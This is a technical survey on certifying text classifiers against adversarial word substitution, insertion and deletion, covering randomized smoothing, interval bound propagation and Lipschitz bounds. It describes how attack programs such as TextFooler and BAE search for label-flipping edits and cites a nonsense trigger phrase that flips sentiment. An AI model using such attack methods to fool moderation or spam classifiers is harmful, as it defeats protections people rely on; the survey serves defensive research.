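# Certified robustness of text classifiers to word substitution and insertion, and joint certificates for voting ensembles

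## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier guarantees

A text classifier assigns one label from a fixed list to a piece of writing. Examples include spam filters, content moderation systems and tools that sort customer reviews into positive and negative. Most text classifiers today are neural networks, and since the late 2010s researchers have shown that small rewordings can change the label such a network assigns, even when the meaning stays the same to a human reader. A robustness certificate is a proof that no edit within a stated set of word edits can change the label the classifier assigns to a particular text.

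Changing one word can be enough to change a label. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained a small neural network on IMDB film reviews. It correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, show a short review in which "quite honestly" becomes "utterly frankly" and "probably" becomes "presumably". Their sentiment model labelled the original positive with 78% confidence and the edited version negative with 59.9% confidence. High confidence on the original text offers little protection. Among the reviews where an attack changed a correct label, Jia and colleagues' normally trained network had put more than 70% confidence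 in the correct label 92% of the time.

Inserting words can also change a classifier's label. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, attacked a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The classifier labelled "This film offers many delights and surprises" positive but "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" negative, although two of the three added words are compliments. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, attacked a BERT classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Changing "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened" moved the label from neutral to contradiction. The inserted words need not make sense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives the example of a glowing film review that a model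 labels negative when "zoning tapping fiennes" is added to the beginning.

### Why surviving an attack proves little

One way to measure robustness is to attack the classifier and find the share of test texts it still labels correctly, called the accuracy under attack. The clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly when the texts are unedited. Most attack programs work by trial and error. Garg and Ramakrishnan's program deletes each word in turn to measure how much the probability of the correct label falls, then starts with the word whose deletion lowers it most. At each word, it tries replacements or insertions proposed by a language model and keeps whichever lowers the probability most, until the label changes or it has tried every word.

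A classifier's measured accuracy under attack depends heavily on which attack program the tester runs. Garg and Ramakrishnan's BERT classifier had a clean accuracy of 96% on Amazon reviews. Its accuracy fell to 30% under TextFooler, an older program that swaps important words for synonyms, and to 11% under their own attack, which could either replace a word or insert one at each position. Some of that gap comes from the wider choice of edits, since TextFooler cannot insert words. But replacement-only attacks also give different results, and which one is stronger depends on the classifier. The replacement-only version of Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack was weaker than TextFooler against BERT, leaving 36% accuracy, but stronger against an older recurrent network on the same reviews, leaving 21% where TextFooler left 31%. A tester who runs only one attack therefore cannot know whether another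 would have lowered the accuracy further.

An attack program's search can also fail against a classifier that isn't robust. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes one way this happens. If a classifier reports a confidence close to 1 on nearly every text, or close to an even split among the labels, a single edit barely changes that confidence, which leaves the attack program with little to guide its search. The search then becomes very slow or fails, and accuracy under attack looks good even though harmful edits may still exist. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Text-CRS* that defences tested only empirically work against particular attacks, and that an attacker who adapts to them can break them.

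A certificate covers every edit the adversary is allowed to make to a text, not only the attacks that have been tried. The edit set of a text $x$, written $S(x)$, contains every text into which the adversary may turn $x$. For an adversary who may replace any word with one of its listed synonyms, *S-GBT* (2026) states the condition as $f(x') = f(x) = y$ for every $x'$ in $S(x)$, where $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the correct label. An ordinary review has far too many edited versions to run the classifier on each, so the proof has to cover them all at once. If it succeeds, no attack that keeps to these edits can change the prediction for that text, whether it is TextFooler or an attack invented later.

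A certificate covers only the kinds of edits its proof addresses. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) proves robustness only to synonym substitution, so *Text-CRS* (Zhang and colleagues) records a certified accuracy of 0% for it against attacks that insert, delete or reorder words. SAFER still correctly labeled an average of 71.8% of the texts that one insertion attack had produced to fool undefended models. A classifier can therefore withstand an attack without a certificate, but nothing guarantees that it will. Text-CRS extends certification to insertion, deletion and reordering, and *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies against edit distance, which is the fewest word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

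A certificate also does not necessarily show that the label is correct. A program that labels every text positive is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier. Some definitions of a certificate therefore require the correct label, as the condition above does, while others require only that the label stay the same.

### Votes, margins and the certified radius

Jia and colleagues certified a single network by computing bounds on its outputs. Most later certificates rest on a vote. Ye and colleagues make many copies of a text, replacing words in each copy at random with near neighbours in meaning, and run an ordinary classifier on every copy. That ordinary model is the base classifier. Each voter is a member, here one altered copy. The vote share of a label is the fraction of members that choose it, and the label with the largest share wins. In symbols, the share of label $c$ is

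$$g(x,c) = \Pr\big[f(Z) = c\big],$$

where $f$ is the base classifier and $Z$ is a random altered copy of $x$. The name for this method, classifying by majority vote over random alterations of the input, is randomized smoothing. The voting margin is the winner's share minus the runner-up's.

Suppose we can prove that no text in the edit set shifts any label's vote share by more than $q$. In the worst case the winner loses $q$ and the runner-up gains $q$, so the winner is guaranteed to keep its lead whenever its margin exceeds $2q$. Say the shares are 0.80 and 0.15, a margin of 0.65. If $q$ is 0.30, the worst case is 0.50 against 0.45 and the label holds. If $q$ is 0.35, the worst case is 0.45 against 0.50, so the label is not certified. The difficult part of the proof is finding a small $q$ that holds for every permitted edit.

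The guarantee applies to the voted classifier, but the base classifier, run once on the edited text, may still misclassify it. Since nobody can run the base classifier on every possible copy, developers estimate the shares from a random sample. Ye and colleagues use a statistical test for this, at a significance level such as 1%, so their certificate has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

The adversary is often limited to a certain number of edits. The bound $q$ then grows with that number, and the certified radius is the largest number of edits for which the proof holds. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which certifies large language models, counts edits by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. A certified radius of 2 then means that no change to any two words alters the label. Since a margin can never exceed 1, the kind of proof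 described above fails once $q$ reaches one half, even for a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues, whose bounds take a different form, measured a similar limit, with the share of certified texts declining as the radius grew and then dropping abruptly to zero.

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at the stated radius. On IMDB reviews, Ye and colleagues' voted version of a small convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 88.09% and a certified accuracy of 81.16% against an adversary who could replace every word with a synonym. It therefore labeled about 7% of the reviews correctly but could not certify them. With BERT as the base classifier, certified accuracy rose to 87.35%. An undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 91% on the same dataset, which fell to 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. These 2020 figures are for models much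 smaller than those in use now, but they were the first to show that a proof could cover most of a test set for a model of BERT's size.

### Sound and tight

A certificate is sound if it never claims robustness for a text whose label some permitted edit changes. A sound certificate may still leave a robust text uncertified. For example, Jia and colleagues' method computes a range for each review that contains every output the permitted edits can produce, and usually some outputs that they can't. If the whole range corresponds to the correct label, the review is robust. If part of it corresponds to the wrong label, the method can't determine whether the review is robust, because permitted edits may not produce any output in that part.

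The number of undecided texts depends on the network. One network, trained on data that included reviews with randomly substituted words, classified 35.2% of test reviews correctly under attack, but only 0.3% could be certified. For the rest, it was unclear whether a stronger attack would succeed or the ranges were too wide. A network trained specifically to keep those ranges narrow classified 75.0% correctly under attack, and 74.2% could be certified, which leaves less than one point in doubt. However, this training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

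Soundness is the most important property because a false certificate is worse than none, and a wrong assumption can make a certificate unsound without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues multiply their bound on the shift in vote shares by a factor between 0 and 1, meant to capture how reliably their method restores the meaning of words it has hidden. Setting that factor too low makes the claimed radius too large. Their radius also applies to a version of the text that a language model has first cut down to its most informative words, and a reader could easily mistake it for a guarantee about the original.

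A method that certifies nothing is sound, so it also matters how tight the bound is. A bound is tight if it cannot be improved without more information about the classifier. Ye and colleagues prove that theirs is tight by constructing another classifier that has the same top two vote shares on the original text, and whose shares move by the full $q$ under some permitted edit. Anyone who knows only the vote shares cannot tell the two classifiers apart, so they must allow for the worse one. The actual classifier may be less fragile, and a proof that used the network's internal details might certify more.

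### Three kinds of member

A developer can obtain votes by classifying altered copies of the text, by dividing its words into fixed groups and having the base classifier vote on each group, or by training several models that each vote on the whole text. The margin calculation looks similar in all three cases, but a single edit affects the votes differently in each, so the proofs differ too.

When the copies are random, chance decides which ones contain an edit, so the proof is about probabilities. Suppose each copy keeps 10 of a text's 100 words, chosen at random, and hides the rest. A given edited word then appears in about a tenth of the copies, and at least one of two edited words appears in about 19%, by the counting formula that Wang and colleagues use. The other 81% are the same as they would be without the edits, so no vote share can change by more than about 0.19, and a prediction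 with a margin above about 0.38 survives any two substitutions.

With fixed groups, the certificate is deterministic. Each word belongs to exactly one group, so one substitution can change at most one vote, and the proof only requires counting votes. If nine groups vote seven to two, two substitutions can at worst make the vote five to four, which leaves the winner unchanged, but a third could reverse the result. Insertions are harder to certify when the grouping depends on position, because one new word shifts every later word, possibly into a different group.

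When an ensemble's models are trained separately and each reads the whole edited text, a single changed word can change all the votes at once, so even a unanimous vote does not by itself guarantee that the prediction is robust. If two of three models are each certified for the same label against the same set of edits, the majority vote is also certified. If only one is, it may still be possible to prove that the majority vote is robust, because the adversary must submit the same text to every model, and the edits that fool the second model may not fool the third. A joint certificate is a guarantee for the combined decision of several models against one shared adversary. It can succeed where separate certificates fail, but it is harder to compute.

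Wang and colleagues combine these kinds by giving altered copies of a text to several different language models and taking the majority answer.

Whichever members a developer chooses, the first step is to define the allowed edits, because every later claim refers to them. The developer then certifies a single classifier or a single vote, and after that proves the guarantee for the members in combination. Attacking the finished classifier is still worthwhile. If an attack changes a label inside a certified radius, there is a mistake in the proof or the code, and if an attack succeeds on an uncertified text, that text was in fact fragile. The developer then reports certified accuracy alongside accuracy under attack for the same edit set. Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack.

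## Choosing which word edits to certify against

Most certificates for text classifiers use one of three edit sets. The narrowest lets the adversary replace words only with synonyms from a list. The second lets the adversary replace a limited number of words with any others, and the broadest also allows insertion and deletion. The choice determines what certified accuracy means, since two classifiers can both reach 75% certified accuracy but protect against quite different attacks.

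### Replacing words with listed synonyms

The defender writes a table that gives each word a set of synonyms. The adversary may change every word in the text at once, but only to words the table allows. Most tables come from a word embedding, which places words used in similar contexts close together. A typical rule takes a word's nearest neighbours up to a maximum number and a maximum distance, for example the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5. This rule can treat opposites as synonyms, since people use "good" and "bad" in much the same contexts. Jia and colleagues therefore measured distances in an embedding that had been adjusted to move opposites apart. They took up to eight neighbours per word within a distance limit, then used a language model to remove neighbours that made the surrounding passage too improbable. *S-GBT*, from June 2026, also builds its synonym sets from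 nearest neighbours within a distance limit, but its definition has no language-model filter.

A synonym of a synonym may mean something else. Jia and colleagues based their table on an attack by Alzantot and colleagues that looked up the neighbours of whatever word was currently in the text, so it could change the same word several times and drift away from the original meaning. Jia and colleagues fixed the synonym sets from the original text and allowed one replacement per word. They also tried grouping each word with its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on, because a classifier that treated all neighbours as one word would be robust automatically. Out of a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

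Another 24,389 words, nearly half the vocabulary, had no neighbours, so the adversary could not change them. A classifier can reach a high certified accuracy by relying on words that have no substitutes in the table. To avoid this problem with words missing from the embedding, Jia and colleagues deleted those words from the IMDB reviews before classification.

For a fixed classifier, removing synonyms from the table leaves the adversary fewer options, so the share of texts on which the classifier is robust cannot fall. With an empty table, every correctly classified text counts as robust. The 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified on IMDB therefore applies to their table, and it is comparable with another paper's figure only if both papers used the same embedding, number of neighbours, distance limit and filter.

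The most important assumption is that the attacker picks replacements only from the defender's table. Real attack programs choose replacements by their own rules. TextFooler, for instance, looks for words whose embedding vectors point in a similar direction to the original word's. If an attacker uses even one word that the table doesn't list for that position, the certificate no longer applies. The defender usually can't detect this, because they see only the edited text.

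### Replacing any word

The defender can drop the table and let the adversary put any word in a limited number of positions. The edit set then contains every text within a stated Hamming distance of the original. This covers every substitution attack within the limit, including misspellings, since a misspelt word counts as another word. The limit is essential because an adversary who could replace every word with any other could turn a text into any other text of the same length, and only a classifier that ignored the words would be robust.

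Dropping the table makes the edit set far larger. Suppose a text has $n$ words, the adversary may replace up to $r$ of them, and each word has $m$ alternatives. The number of texts in the edit set, including the original, is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{r}\binom{n}{k}m^{k}.$$

If each word in a 20-word text has eight synonyms, substituting at most two words gives 1 + 160 + 12,160 = 12,321 possible texts, including the original. If any word in a 30,000-word vocabulary can be substituted, each word has 29,999 alternatives and the total is about 1.7 × 10^11.

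If the edit set is small enough, the defender can certify a text by running the classifier on every permitted version of it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point this out for a fixed number of substitutions in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They bound the number of texts by $\binom{n}{r}v^{r}$, where $v$ is the size of the largest synonym set, including the original word. In the 20-word example the bound is 190 × 81 = 15,390, slightly above the exact count of 12,321 because it counts some texts more than once. A classifier that reads a thousand texts a second would finish the 12,321 synonym variants in about 12 seconds, but would take more than five years to read the 1.7 × 10^11 variants that allow any word as a substitute.

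In longer texts, even synonym substitutions are too numerous to check exhaustively. In a 231-word text with eight synonyms per word, five substitutions produce about 1.7 × 10^14 variants. If the adversary may change every word, the number of variants is the product of the sizes of the synonym sets, which for the 20-word text is 9^20, or about 1.2 × 10^19. Jia and colleagues report a median of 10^31 possible variants for IMDB reviews and a maximum of 10^271. A 231-word review, about the average length on IMDB, would have about 10^220 variants if every word had eight synonyms. The median is far lower, so most words in a typical review must have few synonyms or none.

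### Inserting and deleting words

A substitution certificate gives no guarantee against insertion. Hamming distance is defined only for texts of equal length, so a text with an added word is outside the edit set at any radius. Padding the shorter text with blanks to match the lengths rarely helps, because the inserted word shifts every later word by one position. Inserting a word at the beginning of a 20-word text can change all 20 positions and the blank after them, which gives a Hamming distance of 21.

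Certified radii are much smaller than that. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) tested RanMASK, which certifies against substitution by hiding random words, and found a median certified radius of 2 on IMDB with 90% of the words hidden.

Under edit distance, the same insertion is one edit. Moving a word from the beginning of a text to the end counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, even though it can change the word at every position. An edit-distance certificate therefore also covers small reorderings, and the defender only has to assume that the attacker makes no more than the stated number of edits. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an attack program inserted two words into a spam email to fool an undefended classifier. Their classifier had a certified radius of 3 on that email, so the insertion could not change the email's label.

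Attacks can reduce accuracy without substituting any words. Zhang and colleagues report that an attack that only deletes unimportant words reduced accuracy by 51.78% on average, and they cite an average fall of 15.4% for BERT when an attacker only reorders words. Text-CRS's insertion radii measure how far words move and how much their embeddings change, not the number of edits.

A certified radius means little without the list of permitted operations. Changing "found" to "discovered" takes one edit if the adversary may substitute words, but two if the adversary may only insert and delete them. A certified radius of 4 under insertion and deletion therefore covers at most two substitutions. An adversary who may only delete words cannot make this change.

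Huang and colleagues' classifier takes a vote over copies of the text with words deleted at random. Its certified radius is the same whether the adversary may only substitute words or may also insert and delete them, because substitution is the most damaging operation for this kind of proof. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the same result for a fixed number of edits, with the worst case reached when all of them are substitutions. Forbidding substitution leaves the radius unchanged or makes it larger.

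Restricting the operations can also mean that one text can be edited into another but not back. This matters because a classifier may receive a text that someone has already edited, and the defender wants to know whether the original would have received the same label. When insertion, deletion and substitution are all allowed, the distance between two texts is the same in both directions, so a certificate computed on the received text also covers the original. If the attacker could only insert words, the defender needs a certificate against deletion, because getting back to the original means deleting words from the received text. Synonym tables can have the same problem, since one word may be among another's eight nearest neighbours without the reverse being true.

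For a text of 20 different words, with eight synonyms a word in the first row and a 30,000-word vocabulary in the others, the three edit sets have these sizes:

| Permitted edits | Texts within one edit | Texts within two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution from a synonym set | 161 | 12,321 |
| Substitution by any word | 599,981 | about 1.7 × 10^11 |
| Substitution, insertion and deletion | about 1.2 million | about 7.4 × 10^11 |

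Insertions account for most of the growth in the last row. Two substitutions can fall in 190 pairs of positions, two insertions can be placed in 231 ways, and a substitution and an insertion can be combined in 400 distinct ways. Each arrangement allows nearly 30,000² choices of words. Deletions add very few texts because they involve no new words.

### Comparing radii by counting texts

A radius of 2 in Hamming distance and a radius of 2 in edit distance are different guarantees. To compare them, Huang and colleagues count the texts inside each certified radius and report the base-10 logarithm of the count. On IMDB, their method and RanMASK both had a median certified radius of 2, but the median logarithm was 14.49 for edit distance and 14.02 for Hamming distance, so the edit-distance count was about three times as large. The edit-distance count is a lower bound, about one order of magnitude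 below the true count.

Modest gains in radius look enormous when reported as orders of magnitude. *AdaptDel*, which varies the share of deleted words with the length of the text, reports that the median number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. In Huang and colleagues' results for IMDB, median radii of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to logarithms of about 7.5, 14.5 and 21.2, so each extra edit adds roughly seven orders of magnitude. At that rate, a gain of 30 orders of magnitude means four or five more edits. *AdaptDel* also reports that the mean certified radius rose by more than 50%, which gives a better sense of the improvement.

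The count also grows with the length of the text and the size of the assumed vocabulary, regardless of the classifier. Nearly all the texts it includes are nonsense, with random words dropped into ordinary sentences. An edit set with a larger count also doesn't necessarily contain a set with a smaller one. A typical IMDB review has about 10^31 synonym variants and about 10^14 texts within two edits, yet the synonym set leaves out every text with an inserted word.

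The number of texts a certificate covers also does not show how many attacks it prevents. Yang and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDB and succeeded on more than 89.7% of texts by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet in more than 90% of the cases they tested, random replacements left the label unchanged with a probability above 0.9. The harmful variants were spread widely but made up only a small fraction of the total, and a single one is enough to rule out a certificate.

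### Words and tokens

A certificate must also specify whether it counts edits in words or tokens. Language models usually split text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words, while most attack programs change whole words. Replacing a common word with a rare one may therefore replace one token with four. A certified radius of 3 tokens might not cover that change, but a radius of 3 words covers it however many tokens the new word contains.

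Huang and colleagues define edits on words, meaning the strings between spaces, and the classifier then splits the edited text into its own tokens. A misspelling therefore counts as one edit, while splitting a word in two with a space counts as two, a substitution and an insertion. The same proof works with single characters as the unit, but replacing a long word can then take many edits. Their counts of texts mix words and tokens slightly, since they assume a vocabulary of 50,265, the number of tokens in the language model RoBERTa, although far more strings can appear between two spaces.

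### Edits and meaning

Researchers chose these edit sets partly because they can prove robustness against them. A defender usually wants a guarantee against changes that leave the correct label the same, and the number of edits is a poor measure of whether a change does that. *AdaptDel* describes edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

A single word edit can reverse a text's meaning. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "this film is not good" as negative, with a certified radius of 1 in word edit distance. Deleting "not" is one edit, so a sound certificate guarantees that the classifier also labels "this film is good" as negative, which is a mistake. The best radius for such a text is zero, and a method that certifies a larger one makes the classifier worse.

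How often this happens depends on the task. Huang and colleagues note that one adjective can determine the sentiment of a review, whereas fake-news detection usually draws on features spread through the whole article. Their results fit this. The median certified radius when they deleted 90% of the words was 2 on IMDB but 6 on both a spam dataset and a fake-news dataset of similar text length.

A text can also keep its meaning after many edits. "I enjoyed every minute" and "there wasn't a dull moment" mean much the same in a film review, but they share no words and are five edits apart. Attacks that paraphrase whole sentences can make changes like this throughout a review, so the total number of edits can far exceed a radius of 2 or even 10.

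Synonym sets follow meaning more closely, and they let the adversary change the whole text. According to Jia and colleagues, human judges found that the substitutions in Alzantot and colleagues' attack kept the original label. The judges saw only examples that the attack had produced, not every combination the synonym table allows. Some of the swaps in Jia and colleagues' examples are poor. "Beautiful movie" became "handsome movie", "worst writing" became "toughest writing", and "till" became "unless" in a review whose writer couldn't wait till a film came out on DVD. A certificate over this table requires the classifier to keep its label on every combination, including texts that a human reader might no longer be sure how to label.

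The choice should also depend on who is likely to attack the classifier. Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone has much reason to attack a classifier of film reviews or news topics, so they added spam and unreliable news to their tests. A spammer only needs the message to get through and has no reason to limit edits to a synonym table.

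## Certifying one model by bounding its outputs

A classifier gives each label a score and predicts the label with the highest one. The most direct way to certify a text against a chosen edit set is to find the lowest score the correct label can get, and the highest score each rival can get, under any permitted edit. If the correct label's lowest score is above every rival's highest, no permitted edit changes the prediction. Finding these extremes exactly is impractical for real networks. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, note that the closely related problem of measuring the distance to the nearest input with a different label is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. Researchers instead compute bounds that are certain to contain the true range of each score but may be wider than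 it.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces each number inside the network with an interval that contains every value the number can take under the permitted edits. Researchers first used it on image classifiers. Jia and colleagues applied it to text in 2019, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (a different Huang from the lead author of *CERT-ED*).

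The calculation starts with the word vectors. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, often 300 of them. For the word at position $i$, let $W_i$ be the word itself together with its permitted synonyms, and let $\phi(w)_j$ be the $j$-th number in the vector of word $w$. Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest value of each number:

$$\ell_{ij}=\min_{w\in W_i}\phi(w)_j,\qquad u_{ij}=\max_{w\in W_i}\phi(w)_j.$$

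These intervals form a box around the vectors of all the permitted words. The next step pushes the box through the layers. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights $a_j$ and adds a constant $b$. Its output is highest when positive weights meet the upper ends of the intervals and negative weights meet the lower ends:

$$u^{\text{out}}=\sum_{a_j>0}a_j u_j+\sum_{a_j<0}a_j \ell_j+b.$$

Swapping $u_j$ and $\ell_j$ gives the lowest output. Many networks follow a linear layer with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A larger input to the ReLU never gives a smaller output, so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the new bounds.

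Suppose a review consists of the single word "good", which the adversary may replace with "nice", and each word's vector has only two numbers, $(x_1,x_2)$. The network has one linear layer and one ReLU:

$$\text{positive}=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad \text{negative}=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1+1).$$

| | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|
| "good", vector (3, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| "nice", vector (2, 2) | 4 | 1 |
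| "decent", vector (1, 3) | 4 | 3 |
| Bounds for "good" and "nice" | 3 to 5 | 0 to 1 |
| Bounds for all three words | 2 to 6 | 0 to 3 |

With "good" and "nice", the first number lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2. The positive score is at least 3 and the negative score is at most 1, so the review is certified. If the adversary may also use "decent", both numbers range from 1 to 3. The lower bound on the positive score drops to 2 and the upper bound on the negative score rises to 3, so the certificate fails, even though the network labels all three words positive.

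The failure comes from comparing scores that cannot occur together. The positive score falls to 2 only at (1, 1), a corner of the box that belongs to no word, and the negative score rises to 3 only at (1, 3). At every point in the box, the positive score is at least 1 higher than the negative score. A method that bounded the difference between the two scores would have certified the review.

Larger networks lose precision in the same way at every layer. The output interval of a linear layer has width $\sum_j|a_j|(u_j-\ell_j)$, so the weighted input widths add up even where the actual changes would cancel out. Jia and colleagues also derived rules for multiplication and for softmax, which turns scores into proportions. The upper bound for softmax is computed with one score at its highest and all the others at their lowest, even if no text produces that combination. These rules let them certify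 networks with attention, which weighs words against each other, and LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. In an LSTM, imprecision can grow along the whole length of the text. Their best LSTM reached a certified accuracy of 63.0% on IMDB, against 74.2% for the convolutional network, which looks at a few neighbouring words at once.

### When the adversary may change only a few words

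The box above allows a change at every position. If the adversary may change only two words, the same box still contains texts in which every word has changed, so it gives the defender no benefit from the limit. Huang and colleagues use a smaller shape. They list every text $p_m$ that differs from the original $x_0$ by one substitution, and for a limit of $\delta$ substitutions they move each one $\delta$ times as far from the original:

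$$z_m=x_0+\delta\,(p_m-x_0).$$

A text with $\delta$ substitutions at different positions is the average of $\delta$ of these points, so it lies in the convex hull of the points and $x_0$. The method runs each point through the first layer, records the lowest and highest value of each output, and uses ordinary interval bounds for the later layers. It therefore needs one first-layer calculation per single substitution rather than one per combination.

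The list of single substitutions can still be long. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, report tens of thousands for long texts with large alphabets. They also explain that interval methods usually need a synonym list because, if any word may replace any other, each position's box covers the whole vocabulary and the bounds have to hold for every possible text of that length.

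### Training for the certificate, and what it costs

Interval bounds certify almost nothing on a network trained in the usual way. Jia and colleagues' normally trained convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 0.1% on IMDB. Its accuracy under attack was also low, at 7.9%, so loose bounds were only part of the reason. Random rewording during training did little for the bounds on IMDB or on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, an attention network trained this way kept 70.8% accuracy under attack, but its certified accuracy was only 1.4%.

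Jia and colleagues therefore put the bound into the training loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$(1-\kappa)\cdot\text{ordinary loss}+\kappa\cdot\text{upper bound on the loss under any permitted edit}.$$

During training, the weight $\kappa$ rises from zero and the boxes grow from small to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. Huang and colleagues use a similar loss, which sets the correct label's score to its lower bound and every other score to its upper bound. Jia and colleagues' training raised the attention network's certified accuracy on SNLI to 72.4%, and its accuracy under attack was 73.7%.

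The network also had to learn word vectors that fit into small boxes. Jia and colleagues passed standard vectors through an extra trainable layer and built the boxes from its output. Without that layer, or with boxes built from its input instead, the convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews they used for tuning.

This training lowered clean accuracy by eight points on IMDB and, for Jia and colleagues' simplest network, from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Their robust IMDB network reached only 86% on its own training reviews, while the normally trained network reached 89% on unseen reviews. Making the network wider or deeper did not help. The loss can be much larger with more labels. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compared defences on Yahoo! Answers, where the classifier sorts questions into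 ten topics. Interval training reduced the clean accuracy of a convolutional network from 72.6% to 63.1% and that of a bidirectional LSTM from 74.7% to 54.3%.

Computing the certificates takes little time. For the robust IMDB network, Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while their attack program took over three hours on the same reviews. Training took two to four times as long as usual.

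### Tighter shapes, and transformers

La Malfa and colleagues get tighter bounds by enclosing each activation function, such as a ReLU, between two straight lines. The lines preserve some information about how an output depends on the inputs, which intervals discard. For each text, their method finds a distance in the word-vector space within which the label cannot change, and a separate search for substitutions that change the label gives an upper limit on that distance. They tested convolutional networks and LSTMs on reviews cut to 100 words. For some IMDB reviews, the guaranteed distance exceeded the width of the vector space, which proves that replacing any one word with any other leaves the label unchanged.

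Transformers, the networks behind BERT and current language models, are harder to bound. Every layer mixes each word's vector with all the others through attention, which multiplies two uncertain quantities. After several layers, the intervals can be too wide to certify anything. In January 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues listed two methods for certifying transformers, published in 2020 and 2021, and both handle only synonym substitution. Their techniques include zonotopes, shapes that record when several numbers depend on the same source of uncertainty. The bounding methods from 2025 and 2026 described below do not certify transformers.

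### Programmable edits in LSTMs

ARC, which Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni published in 2021, certifies LSTMs against edits that the user defines as small programs. Examples include replacing a word with a synonym, deleting a filler word such as "the", and duplicating a word. Intervals over a fixed number of positions cannot represent deletion or duplication, because these edits change the text's length. An LSTM processes text one word at a time, so it can handle a deletion as a skipped step and a duplication as a repeated one.

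ARC computes a box around all the states the LSTM can be in after a given number of words and edits, and uses it to compute the next box. It can therefore reuse most of the computation for edited texts that begin the same way. The boxes are still intervals, so they widen as the number of edits grows. According to Bouri and Saoud, the method works for up to two substitutions and gets much worse beyond that.

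### Edit distance from a Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to bound how much one edit can change the scores and divide the text's margin by that amount. Let $g_c(x)$ be the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival label $c$. A number $G_c$ is a Lipschitz constant for this margin if, for all texts $x$ and $x'$,

$$|g_c(x)-g_c(x')|\le G_c\,d(x,x'),$$

where $d$ is the edit distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues then certify the radius

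$$\min_{c}\left\lfloor\frac{g_c(x)}{G_c}\right\rfloor,$$

which rounds each ratio down to a whole number and takes the smallest. With a margin of 7 and a constant of 3, two edits can lower the margin by at most 6, so the radius is 2.

Their constant is a product with one factor per layer. The factor for the input layer is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. This covers insertion and deletion, which add or remove a vector, and substitution, which exchanges one for another. Each convolutional layer contributes the summed sizes of its filter's weights, because one character appears in several overlapping windows. The last factor measures how differently the final layer weighs the two labels. The method works for convolutional networks that sum their outputs over all positions. Inserting a character shifts the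 later outputs, but the sum does not depend on their order.

During training, the developer divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, a step that *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also describes. This stops the network from raising its margins simply by using larger weights. Dividing the layers of a finished network would leave every radius unchanged, because the margins and the network's Lipschitz constant would shrink by the same factor.

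On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, the resulting network had a certified accuracy of 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two. Each certificate takes a single run of the network, and the method was at least 10,000 times faster than the earlier methods Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested. It is also deterministic, but it counts edits in characters, and changing "found" to "discovered" takes eight. A radius of 2 therefore protects against a couple of typos but not against most synonym substitutions.

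### Bounds on derivatives

Bouri and Saoud bound the network's derivatives with a Growth Bound Matrix $M$. Each entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the absolute value of the derivative of output $F_i$ with respect to input $j$ anywhere in the permitted range. If an edit moves the input by $\delta$, output $i$ can therefore change by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. The matrix is more detailed than a single Lipschitz constant because it has a separate limit for each input. Bouri and Saoud also present its largest entry as a Lipschitz constant, but this holds only if the input change is measured as $\sum_j |\delta_j|$.

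*S-GBT*, from June 2026, adds a bound $T_{ijk}$ on the second derivatives, which measure how fast the first derivatives themselves change. Its Proposition 1 states that

$$F_i(x)-\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|-\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|\;\le\;F_i(x+\delta)\;\le\;F_i(x)+\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

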